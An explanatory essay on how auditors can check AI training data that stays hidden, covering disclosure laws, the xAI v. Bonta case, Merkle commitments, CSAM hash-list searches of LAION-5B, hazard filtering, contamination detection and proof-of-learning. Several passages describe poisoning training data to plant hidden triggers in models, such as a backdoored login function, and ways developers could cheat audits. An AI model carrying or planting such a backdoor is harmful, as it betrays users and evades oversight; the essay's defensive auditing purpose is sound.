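# Auditing training data for safety without seeing the data

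## What an auditor can learn about data that stays hidden

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as text, code and images. The developer, the company that builds the model, collects and filters this data and runs the training, and in most cases nobody outside the company sees the data. Auditing hidden training data means getting a trustworthy answer to a question about the data while it stays with the developer. The developer must convince the auditor that the answer is true, and the auditor, who may be a regulator, a customer, a safety institute or a rights holder, is not allowed to inspect the data. Cryptography papers call the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier.

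Four concerns bring auditors to the data.

Poisoning means placing records in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its users do not want, often one that a hidden trigger sets off. An attacker might upload a few hundred files to a public code-sharing site, each with the same odd comment above a login function that accepts any password. A coding model trained on those files could write sound login code except in projects that contain that comment.

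Dangerous content is material that would help someone do serious harm, such as a laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily. A model that has learned the protocol may give it to anyone who gets around its refusals.

Benchmark contamination occurs when the training data contains test questions or answers. If a student posts a maths test with worked solutions on a forum, and the developer's web crawler collects the post for the training data, the model's score on that test will partly measure memory.

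Training data may include people's work or personal details without their consent. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator trying to find out whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on one of their drawings.

### Why developers withhold the data

Developers treat their choice and mixture of data sources as a trade secret. In its court case against California, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Regulators accept part of this argument. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims to protect commercially sensitive information about data sources and about exactly how companies curate data and train models.

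Training data also contains personal data, such as users' conversations with a chatbot or patients' letters in a medical dataset. Privacy law may forbid the developer from sharing this data, even if it is willing to.

Litigation gives developers another reason to hide their data. A developer that publishes a list of the books in its training data gives every author on the list evidence for a lawsuit. Copyright suits have encouraged companies to be secretive about what their datasets contain and how they make them, as Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*.

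Finally, some material is illegal even to possess. A large collection of images from the web can include child sexual abuse images, and in most countries an auditor who received copies to check them would commit a crime. More openness cannot solve this problem, so the check has to work on data that the auditor never holds.

### What the public gets today

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main provision, section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires the developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the presence of copyrighted works or personal information, any cleaning of the data, and the period of collection. Developers may give the number of data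 points as a general range. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only a federal body can use. It sets no penalty of its own, but Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route to enforcement.

No topic on the list concerns poisoned records, hazardous instructions or test questions. A developer might mention them under data cleaning, but a summary can meet every requirement of the statute without addressing three of the four concerns.

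The early disclosures give little information about consent. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data into public internet material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. Orr notes that a copyright holder cannot tell from these categories whether a particular work is included.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content using the European Commission's form. The form is more specific than the California list in requiring providers to name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the form. The form requires less detail elsewhere. Providers choose among three very broad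 ranges for the size of each type of data, and they need not disclose the exact mix. They must list private datasets obtained from third parties without a commercial licence only if those datasets are already publicly known. An illustrator whose website falls outside the top 10% may ask the provider whether it used the site. The Commission recommends that the provider answer but does not require it.

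Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure, and scored all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss model family Apertus came first, with 92.9% for transparency. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33.3%; its answer on the use of public data was that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information. These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a summary can earn a good grade while disclosing little. Bria AI, for example, earned an A for usefulness with a summary that describes training only on licensed data, for which the form requires relatively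 little information.

At that time the Commission could not yet punish anyone. Its AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can now seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later in August 2026 the Commission demanded details of copyright compliance from more than 30 companies. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that many developers had by then supplied only sketchy summaries or none.

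Even full enforcement would not provide the information the illustrator wants. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a model was trained on specific content.

xAI challenged California's law in court on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty took effect, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It asked the federal district court to stop the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing the law during the case. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and unconstitutionally takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries give consumers facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate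 court* (2026) quotes the attorney general calling this "classic commercial speech". The state adds that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also faulted the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling did not declare the law constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026).

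xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. The Knight Institute (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes its own brief in support of the law, which argues that the courts should review accurate product disclosures under a relaxed standard. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

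The case is about how much a developer must describe, and neither side proposes that anyone test the description. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces such laws in part to academics who wanted disclosures to work like nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a nutrition label by buying the food and measuring the sugar, but nobody outside the company can test the data this way.

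### The three questions

An audit that goes beyond the developer's word has to answer three questions.

1. Is the audited dataset all of the data that trained this model?
2. Did the developer compute the test correctly?
3. Does passing the test mean that the concern is absent?

A very small dataset shows how these differ. Suppose a developer trained a model on four records: a newspaper report on a wheat harvest, a recipe for lentil soup, a forum post and a page of software documentation. An auditor wants to know whether the model was trained on a certain maths test of 100 questions. The developer and the auditor agree on an audit function, the exact computation whose result the auditor will learn. Here the function counts the records that contain any of the 100 questions word for word.

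The forum post paraphrases question 17 and gives a worked answer. The developer runs the function honestly on all four records, and the result is 0. The answer to the first two questions is yes. The answer to the third is no, because the model was trained on question 17 and its solution, and the test checked only for exact copies.

Now suppose the post copies question 17 word for word, so the true count is 1. A developer who wants to hide this can drop the post and run the function on the remaining three records, which gives a correctly computed 0 for the wrong dataset. Or it can keep all four records and report 0 anyway. The auditor receives the same number in each of these cases.

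Each question also needs a different remedy. An auditor can settle the first with evidence that ties a dataset to a model, such as a proof that training on this data produced this model. The second can be addressed with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, or with enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that run an agreed program beyond the owner's control. Cryptography cannot settle the third question, which depends on what is known about how data affects models. Even a flawless proof that a test returned 0 does not show that the test was a good one.

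### Fixing a dataset without showing it

All of these remedies require the dataset to stay the same throughout the audit. If the developer can edit the data between steps without the auditor noticing, the answers may describe different versions of it. A commitment is a short published value that fixes the dataset without revealing it, so the developer can't change the data later without being detected.

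The usual building block is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits. Written in hexadecimal, its value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one. A developer who has published a file's hash therefore cannot later produce a different file that matches it.

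A plain hash does not hide a record from an auditor who can guess it. An auditor who suspects that the second record is a particular lentil soup recipe can hash that recipe and compare the two hashes. The developer prevents this by attaching a new, secret random number to each record before hashing it. The auditor would then have to guess both the recipe and the number.

The developer could hash the whole dataset as one file, but then checking any part of it would mean handing over everything. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids that by hashing in pairs. Write H for the hash function, x1 to x4 for the four records, r1 to r4 for their random numbers, and ‖ for joining two values end to end. The developer first computes a leaf for each record, L1 = H(r1 ‖ x1) and so on up to L4, and then combines the leaves:

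```
               R = H(P12 ‖ P34)
              /                \
    P12 = H(L1 ‖ L2)      P34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
      /        \            /        \
     L1        L2          L3        L4
```

The developer publishes only the root, R, and the number of records. These 32 bytes and a count are the commitment.

Suppose the auditor later asks to see record 3, the forum post. The developer sends the post x3, its random number r3, the neighbouring leaf L4 and the value P12. The auditor then does the following.

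1. Compute L3 = H(r3 ‖ x3).
2. Compute P34 = H(L3 ‖ L4), using the L4 that the developer sent.
3. Compute H(P12 ‖ P34) and compare it with the published R.

If the values match, the post was record 3 when the developer made the commitment. To pass off another text as record 3, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash. The auditor has learned the post and two hash values. The auditor can learn nothing usable from those values about the harvest report, the recipe or the documentation, because the secret random numbers mask all three.

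The method scales well because each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the opening. To check one record out of a billion, the auditor needs about 30 hashes (960 bytes), plus the record and its random number.

The developer has to commit to the training data before the auditor reveals the test, and preferably before training starts. Otherwise, the developer could learn which 100 questions the auditor will look for and delete the forum post before committing.

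Even a well-timed commitment does not show that a model was trained on the committed data. R fixes four records, but a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. Opening records is also a poor way to show that something is absent. If 1,000 of a billion records are poisoned, an auditor who opens 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of opening a poisoned one, and will have read 1,000 records that were supposed to stay hidden. Showing that no record is poisoned requires a computation over the whole committed dataset without opening any of it, and somebody must first define exactly what counts as a poisoned record.

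## Turning a safety concern into a test on hidden data

A computer has to run the audit function on every record, and usually nobody will read the records. "The data contains no dangerous biology" is too vague for a computer to check. Somebody has to decide what to compare the records with, what counts as a match, and what the auditor learns, which might be a yes or no, a count, or the positions of the matching records.

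Recall and precision measure how well an audit function works. Recall is the share of bad records that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are bad. Both are needed because a function that flagged every record would have perfect recall without distinguishing bad records from good ones.

### Known images and hash lists

The simplest case is a search for copies of items already identified. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for this purpose. Their analysts, who may lawfully view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), confirm what an image shows and add its hash to the list. A developer can then check the hashes of its own images against the list without either side having to look at those images.

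Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used such lists to search LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from a web crawl, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Rumours that the data contained abuse images had circulated for some time, but researchers could not lawfully look for the images. Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained how he got around this restriction in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

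1. He began with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe.
2. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture.
3. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may view them, so that they could remove errors.
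4. He used the confirmed matches to find similar images. LAION-5B came with an embedding of each image, a list of numbers that represents its content, and similar images have similar numbers. In one segment of the data, 27 matches led to 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. He ran such candidates through PhotoDNA as well.
5. He ran a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
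6. He compared the exact hashes in the dataset with a US database of known images.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries. The team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so some images that models had trained on could no longer be tested. His gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

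LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. To repair it, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and a further list from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed earlier as a defence against poisoning, so it never had to open a suspect link. LAION found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, removed them, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

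LAION calls its count of 2,236 matched links a strict upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead by now. The bound covers only material that was on the lists in July 2024. The comparison also used ordinary hashes, so a cropped copy of a listed image would not have matched. Lists also go out of date quickly, because an image can't be listed until someone finds it, and IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

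If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, its public change log would have been a directory of abuse images. So it deleted tens of millions of other doubtful entries at the same time, which hid the dangerous links among harmless ones. An auditor of hidden data should also consider how much a result reveals, since a count reveals less than a list of positions.

Thiel could do this because LAION-5B was public. A developer with a hidden dataset can run the same comparison on the data it has committed to and report the number of matches. Zero matches means the dataset contains no file on that list, as of the list's date.

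### Dangerous text and classifiers

Hash lists are of little use for hazardous instructions, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that scores documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one of the best-documented examples in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to remove text that could help with biological weapons from both a training dataset of about 410 million web documents and a smaller, higher-quality set used in the last phase of training. Their stand-in for dangerous text was a set of 24,453 scientific papers on topics such as dual-use virology.

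The first stage is a keyword blocklist. A language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers, then checked whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in the dangerous set, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with two or more of these terms go on to the second stage. The other 91.58% of web documents stay in the dataset without further checks.

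The second stage is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits long documents into chunks, scores each chunk between 0 and 1, and removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold removed 4.96% of the higher-quality text, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. An auditor who accepts a developer's statement that it ran the classifier, without fixing the threshold, therefore leaves the developer a lot of freedom over how much text to remove.

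In tests, the blocklist had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on labelled scientific text and 44% when the test also included web documents, meaning more than half of the documents flagged in the broader test were harmless. The paper gives no separate error rates for the second stage. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data, which gives stronger evidence than recall on labelled documents. On multiple-choice questions about the hazardous topics, chosen to be hard to guess from the answer options, accuracy fell from 43% to about 35% (chance is 25%). General knowledge barely changed. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Other researchers have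 found that filtering does not reliably stop a model from producing toxic text. The filter learned mainly from scientific papers, so it may miss the same knowledge in another form. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by having a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles for the filter's training data.

To turn such a filter into an audit function, the auditor fixes the blocklist, the classifier and the threshold, and the developer reports how many documents score above it.

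### Rare targets and false alarms

The number of documents a classifier flags is hard to interpret when the content it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's one billion documents contain dangerous instructions, and a classifier catches 98% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless documents. It would flag 980 dangerous documents and about one million harmless ones.

| | Documents | Flagged |
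|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 980 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the auditor learns only the total number of flags, the audit fails, because a perfectly clean dataset would also produce about a million. Chance moves that total by roughly 1,000 in either direction, which is as much as all the dangerous documents contribute. The auditor would also need to know the false-positive rate precisely, since a rate of 0.101% instead of 0.1% adds 10,000 flags.

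The precision figures in *Deep Ignorance* need the same caution, because more than a third of the test documents came from the dangerous set. The share is far smaller in an ordinary web crawl, so precision is lower there.

Amazon ran into this problem in 2025. Before training its models, it scanned billions of items from the public web and removed 1,098,047 as possible child abuse images. It reported them all to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other reports. This means 99.6% of the reports were false alarms, even though the scan had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the items it checked.

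Before the review, people had misunderstood the raw count. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a director at the centre called the volume "really an outlier" and wondered where the data came from. Others thought the reports counted AI-generated images. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society thought this mistake could distort policy.

Amazon could correct its count because its staff could look at what the scan had flagged. Someone needs the same access in an audit of hidden data. The developer's own staff could review the flagged items, but the auditor would again have to trust the developer. A trusted third party could review a random sample, but this would disclose some of the data. A second, stricter classifier would reduce false alarms without any disclosure, but it would miss more of the real cases.

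### Benchmark questions

The standard test for benchmark contamination is n-gram overlap. An n-gram is n consecutive words, so a 20-word question contains eight 13-grams (words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on). The audit function counts the training documents that share at least one n-gram with a test question. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020, and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4.

This kind of check takes little computing power, and its result is easy to interpret. *FLUX* (2026) describes a screen of about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. The screen found 243 documents that overlapped with a benchmark, 117 of them with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that developers run this kind of check on their private data and publish the overlap for each test item, with separate figures for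 the question and the reference answer.

A small change of wording defeats a search for shared 13-grams. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school maths problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". The paper's paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps the same numbers and question. The two versions share at most four words in a row, so the search finds nothing. A translation usually shares no run of words with the original.

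Models learn from such copies anyway. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small model by today's standards, on paraphrased test questions. Its score on the maths test GSM-8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and its score on MMLU rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU still raised the MMLU score to 80.9%. They made 16 passes over the MMLU questions to produce a large effect, so these figures show what a developer could do deliberately rather than the effect of an ordinary web crawl.

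Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured accidental contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for "semantic duplicates", records that teach a model to solve a test item without repeating its words. They computed embeddings for all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the pretraining data, selected the records closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether each pair was the same task. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

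Searching for 13-grams would have removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones, and all the standard methods together 10.87% and 0.57%. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about four training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates. When they trained models on artificial duplicates at that rate, scores on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions that had no duplicate in the training data.

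Some of this may not be contamination. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers have explained online for decades. A model that learned it from a tutorial has learned something useful, but its MBPP score is then a weaker guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar problem, which is what most readers of the score want to know. The auditor has to decide what counts as contamination before the test and rely on a language model to apply that definition, and the model makes mistakes. The one that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which they themselves found that the training record covered part of the test problem.

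An audit sometimes needs to compare patients or hospitals rather than individual records. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines models that read microscope images of tissue. It compares their training data with four tests built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples, and finds heavy overlap by patient and by hospital. Overlap by hospital was always higher, and it remained even where removing shared patients appeared to have worked. The paper finds that both kinds of overlap leave traces that inflate scores.

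Word-for-word tests are still worth running. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic-puzzle benchmark ZebraLogic in one of Olmo 3's training sets, even though the Olmo team had a decontamination procedure. The team has since fixed the error.

### Comparing a secret benchmark with secret data

An auditor may also want to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer who receives the questions can train on them. Each side then holds a set of n-grams that it will not show to the other, and both want to know how many n-grams the sets share. A family of protocols called private set intersection does this. One classic version works as follows, where H is a hash function that turns an n-gram into a number.

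1. The auditor picks a secret number b and sends H(x)^b for every n-gram x in the benchmark.
2. The developer picks a secret number a, raises each value to the power a, and returns the results, H(x)^(ab), in random order. It also sends H(y)^a for every n-gram y in the training data.
3. The auditor raises the developer's own values to the power b, which gives H(y)^(ab).
4. The auditor counts the values that appear in both lists.

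The order of the two powers makes no difference, so an n-gram that both sides hold produces the same number in both lists. Both sides do all the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, where nobody knows a practical way to recover x or b from H(x)^b. The developer learns how many n-grams the benchmark has, and the auditor learns the size of the training data and the number of matches.

The protocol would require the developer to send about 16 terabytes for a billion documents of 500 words each, since they contain nearly 500 billion 13-grams and each value takes 32 bytes. A dishonest developer can leave out the n-grams that would match, unless it has to prove that it used the data it committed to. The auditor can also cheat, by mixing guesses about the developer's secrets in with the test questions. The auditor should therefore commit to the benchmark in advance, so that a third party can check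 it later.

A Bloom filter needs far less space. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To add a piece of text, the developer applies several hash functions to it, treats each result as a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece of text, the auditor computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the developer did not add the text. If all are 1, the text is probably in the data, though other entries may have set the same bits.

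In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built such a filter for the Pile, an 825 GiB public text collection. They cut each document into consecutive tiles of 50 characters and added every tile. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, and wrongly reports a match for one lookup in 1,000. When they checked translation tests against it, they found that the Pile contained a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test. The developers of the code model StarCoder host a similar 26 GB filter of their training data that anyone can query (*StarCoder*, 2023).

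The auditor doesn't know where the tiles begin, so they look up every run of 50 characters in a question. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains a complete tile, but a shorter one can be missed. A 300-character question requires 251 lookups, which gives about a 22% chance of at least one false match. Marone and Van Durme deal with this by looking for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. The chance of two false matches lining up this way is only about 0.02%.

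With a Bloom filter, the benchmark stays completely secret because the auditor runs the lookups on its own computer. The training data is less safe, because whoever holds the filter can test as many guesses as they like and confirm, for example, that a particular letter to a doctor is in the data. The tiles make it harder to reconstruct unknown text, since an attacker has to guess the next 50 characters at once. For a sensitive dataset, private set intersection is better because the developer can limit the number of lookups.

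Neither method finds paraphrases, because both compare exact strings. Another approach is to keep the test questions from developers from the start. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tests a secret model on a secret benchmark. Llama 2 7B took 0.0535 seconds per question inside an enclave, compared with 0.0530 on an ordinary machine. With a purely cryptographic protocol, it took 12.3 seconds per question, and the full test of 5,153 questions required about 199 terabytes of communication. Keeping questions secret protects new benchmarks, but not those already on the web.

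### Consent

For the first three concerns, the evidence is in the record itself, but a record does not show whether its owner agreed to its use. The Register reports that an artist found photographs from her surgery in LAION-5B. She had never given permission, but the photographs alone do not show that.

Even an explicit statement in the record may be wrong. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* describes LAION entries in which institutions claim copyright in scans of public-domain works. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, claims copyright in its scan of a painting by Velázquez, who died in 1660. Courts have held that an exact scan of such a work isn't creative enough to be copyrighted. A test that searched for copyright notices would count these images as protected and miss the many protected drawings that carry no notice.

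The answer also depends on dates. Suppose a photographer licensed a picture for AI training until the end of 2024 and registered an opt-out in June 2025. A developer collected the picture in March 2025, after the licence expired but before the opt-out. The record fails the test if the law requires permission, but it passes, at least on the day of collection, if the law only requires developers to respect opt-outs.

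An audit function for consent therefore needs two outside sources. The first is a registry that lists a fingerprint of each work, the rights holder, the uses they allow or refuse, and the dates on which each decision starts and ends. The rights holder has to sign the entry, and someone has to check that the signer owns the work. For images, the fingerprint should be a perceptual hash, so that a resized copy still leads to the right entry. The second source is a collection record for each item in the dataset, with the address, the time and any opt-out notice on the site then. An independent party should sign or timestamp this record, because a developer could otherwise backdate it. The function can then look up each item in the registry and count those that had no valid permission, or had an active refusal, on the date of collection.

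Most works would not be in any registry, so nearly every dataset would pass if the function treated a missing entry as consent, and fail if it treated one as refusal. This choice affects the result more than any matching error, and lawmakers should make it. A registry can also contain false entries, for example when someone uploads another person's drawings to a stock-image site and signs the licence. For personal data, even the first step is uncertain. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links in LAION-5B to material that might contain private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links, but removed them all as a precaution.

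### Testing a random sample

Checking a licence by hand may take an hour, so an auditor might prefer to check a sample. Sampling works well for common problems. If 20% of the records in a dataset lack a licence, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give a figure between 19.2% and 20.8%, whether the dataset has a million records or a billion. The auditor has to draw the record numbers at random after the developer has committed to the data, so that the developer cannot influence which records are checked.

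Rare problems are different. Suppose k of the N records in a dataset are bad. One random draw misses them all with probability 1 − k/N, and n draws miss them all with probability (1 − k/N)^n, which is very close to e^(−nk/N) when bad records are rare. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P ≈ 1 − e^(−nk/N).

Take k = 250, the number of poisoned documents that sufficed to plant a hidden trigger in published experiments, and N = one billion.

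| Records sampled (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 12 million | 95% |

An auditor who finds no bad records in a sample of 10,000 can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.03% of all the records are bad. In a dataset of a billion, that still allows about 300,000 bad records. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a poisoned record on sight.

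An auditor can do much better by sampling where the problem is likely to be. Thiel searched about 32 million of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion entries, chosen mainly for their high "unsafe" scores, and confirmed 1,008 abuse images. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 12 of the 2,236 links that LAION later removed. But targeted sampling requires a score that separates suspicious records from ordinary ones, and an attacker will try to make poisoned records look ordinary. With hidden data, the developer also has to compute the score for every record and convince the auditor that it did so honestly.

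## Tying the audited dataset to the trained model

Every test described so far runs on the committed dataset, which may not be the one that trained the model. Suppose the developer with four records also holds a fifth, a file of login code with a hidden trigger. The developer commits to the four harmless records, trains on all five, and truthfully answers every question about the four. The auditor finds nothing wrong, even though the fifth record has poisoned the model.

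The fifth record is undeclared data, meaning training data that the developer left out of the commitment. The developer can mix it into the declared training run, start that run from a model already trained on it, or train the audited model further on it before release.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license web data to AI companies. The trust could plant secret phrases in its data and later test whether a company's model can complete them, which would show that the company had used the data. But a company that also trained on secret data of its own would pass the test. To show that the model was trained on nothing else, the auditor needs evidence about the training run itself.

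### Proof-of-learning

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of records and measures the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts those records badly. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L

Here W(t) is the set of weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient (how the loss changes with each weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Anyone who has W(t), the batch and the settings can compute W(t+1), so an auditor can check a long run in pieces.

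In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) used this fact to build a scheme meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it.

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, every k steps. It also logs the settings, which records went into each batch, and a hash of those records.
2. The developer encrypts this log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
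3. The auditor tests whether the starting weights look random. Trained weights fail this test quickly. For one small image model they failed after seven steps on average, when the model was still barely better than guessing.
4. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest training mostly moves the weights by small amounts, so large moves deserve the most suspicion.
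5. For each selected segment, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the logged batches and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between the two is at most a tolerance, δ.

A developer that starts from an existing model also has to supply a proof for that model and for each earlier model it was built from, back to a random initialization.

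The tolerance is necessary because two runs of the same training code rarely give identical weights. A graphics processor (GPU) can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. To measure how these differences grow, Jia and colleagues trained an image model for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and batches. The two finished models were 95.5% as far apart as two models trained independently. Repeating a single step gave a difference of only 0.1% on the same scale. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the full-run figure to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

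An auditor therefore can't expect to get the same model by repeating a whole run, and has to check segments short enough for the noise to stay small. In these experiments, one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough. The auditor also needs suitable hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that training on a different type of GPU can produce different weights even with the same data order and random seed. The tolerance also makes some cheating possible, since any change that moves the weights by less than δ will pass.

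Segment checks can also expose a lot of data. If the auditor repeats a randomly chosen share q of the steps in each of E passes through the data, it can expect to see 1 − (1 − q)^E of the records. With q at 3%, the auditor would see 3% of the dataset after one pass and 99.8% after 200, the number of passes in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers later produced false proofs that passed the checks with less computation than training requires. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no method of choosing segments had a formal security guarantee.

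The scheme also addresses a different kind of cheat, a model thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer under audit has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay as much again to hide what data went into it.

### A stricter definition

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. Suppose a developer trained on an ordered dataset D* and obtained the weights W*. It gives the auditor a transcript, which consists of a dataset, the training settings and a series of checkpoints ending in W*. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

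- If the transcript is true, the auditor accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the transcript names any dataset other than D*, the auditor rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible computation the developer used to produce it.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The second condition is a soundness guarantee that holds even against developers who spend more on deception than they spent on training.

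Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet this definition. They propose running tests that take little computation on every segment of a training run, then using the results to choose a few segments to repeat. Cryptographic proofs of training could meet the definition in principle, but they judged these too slow in practice. To repeat every run in full, a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits.

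### Traces of recently seen data

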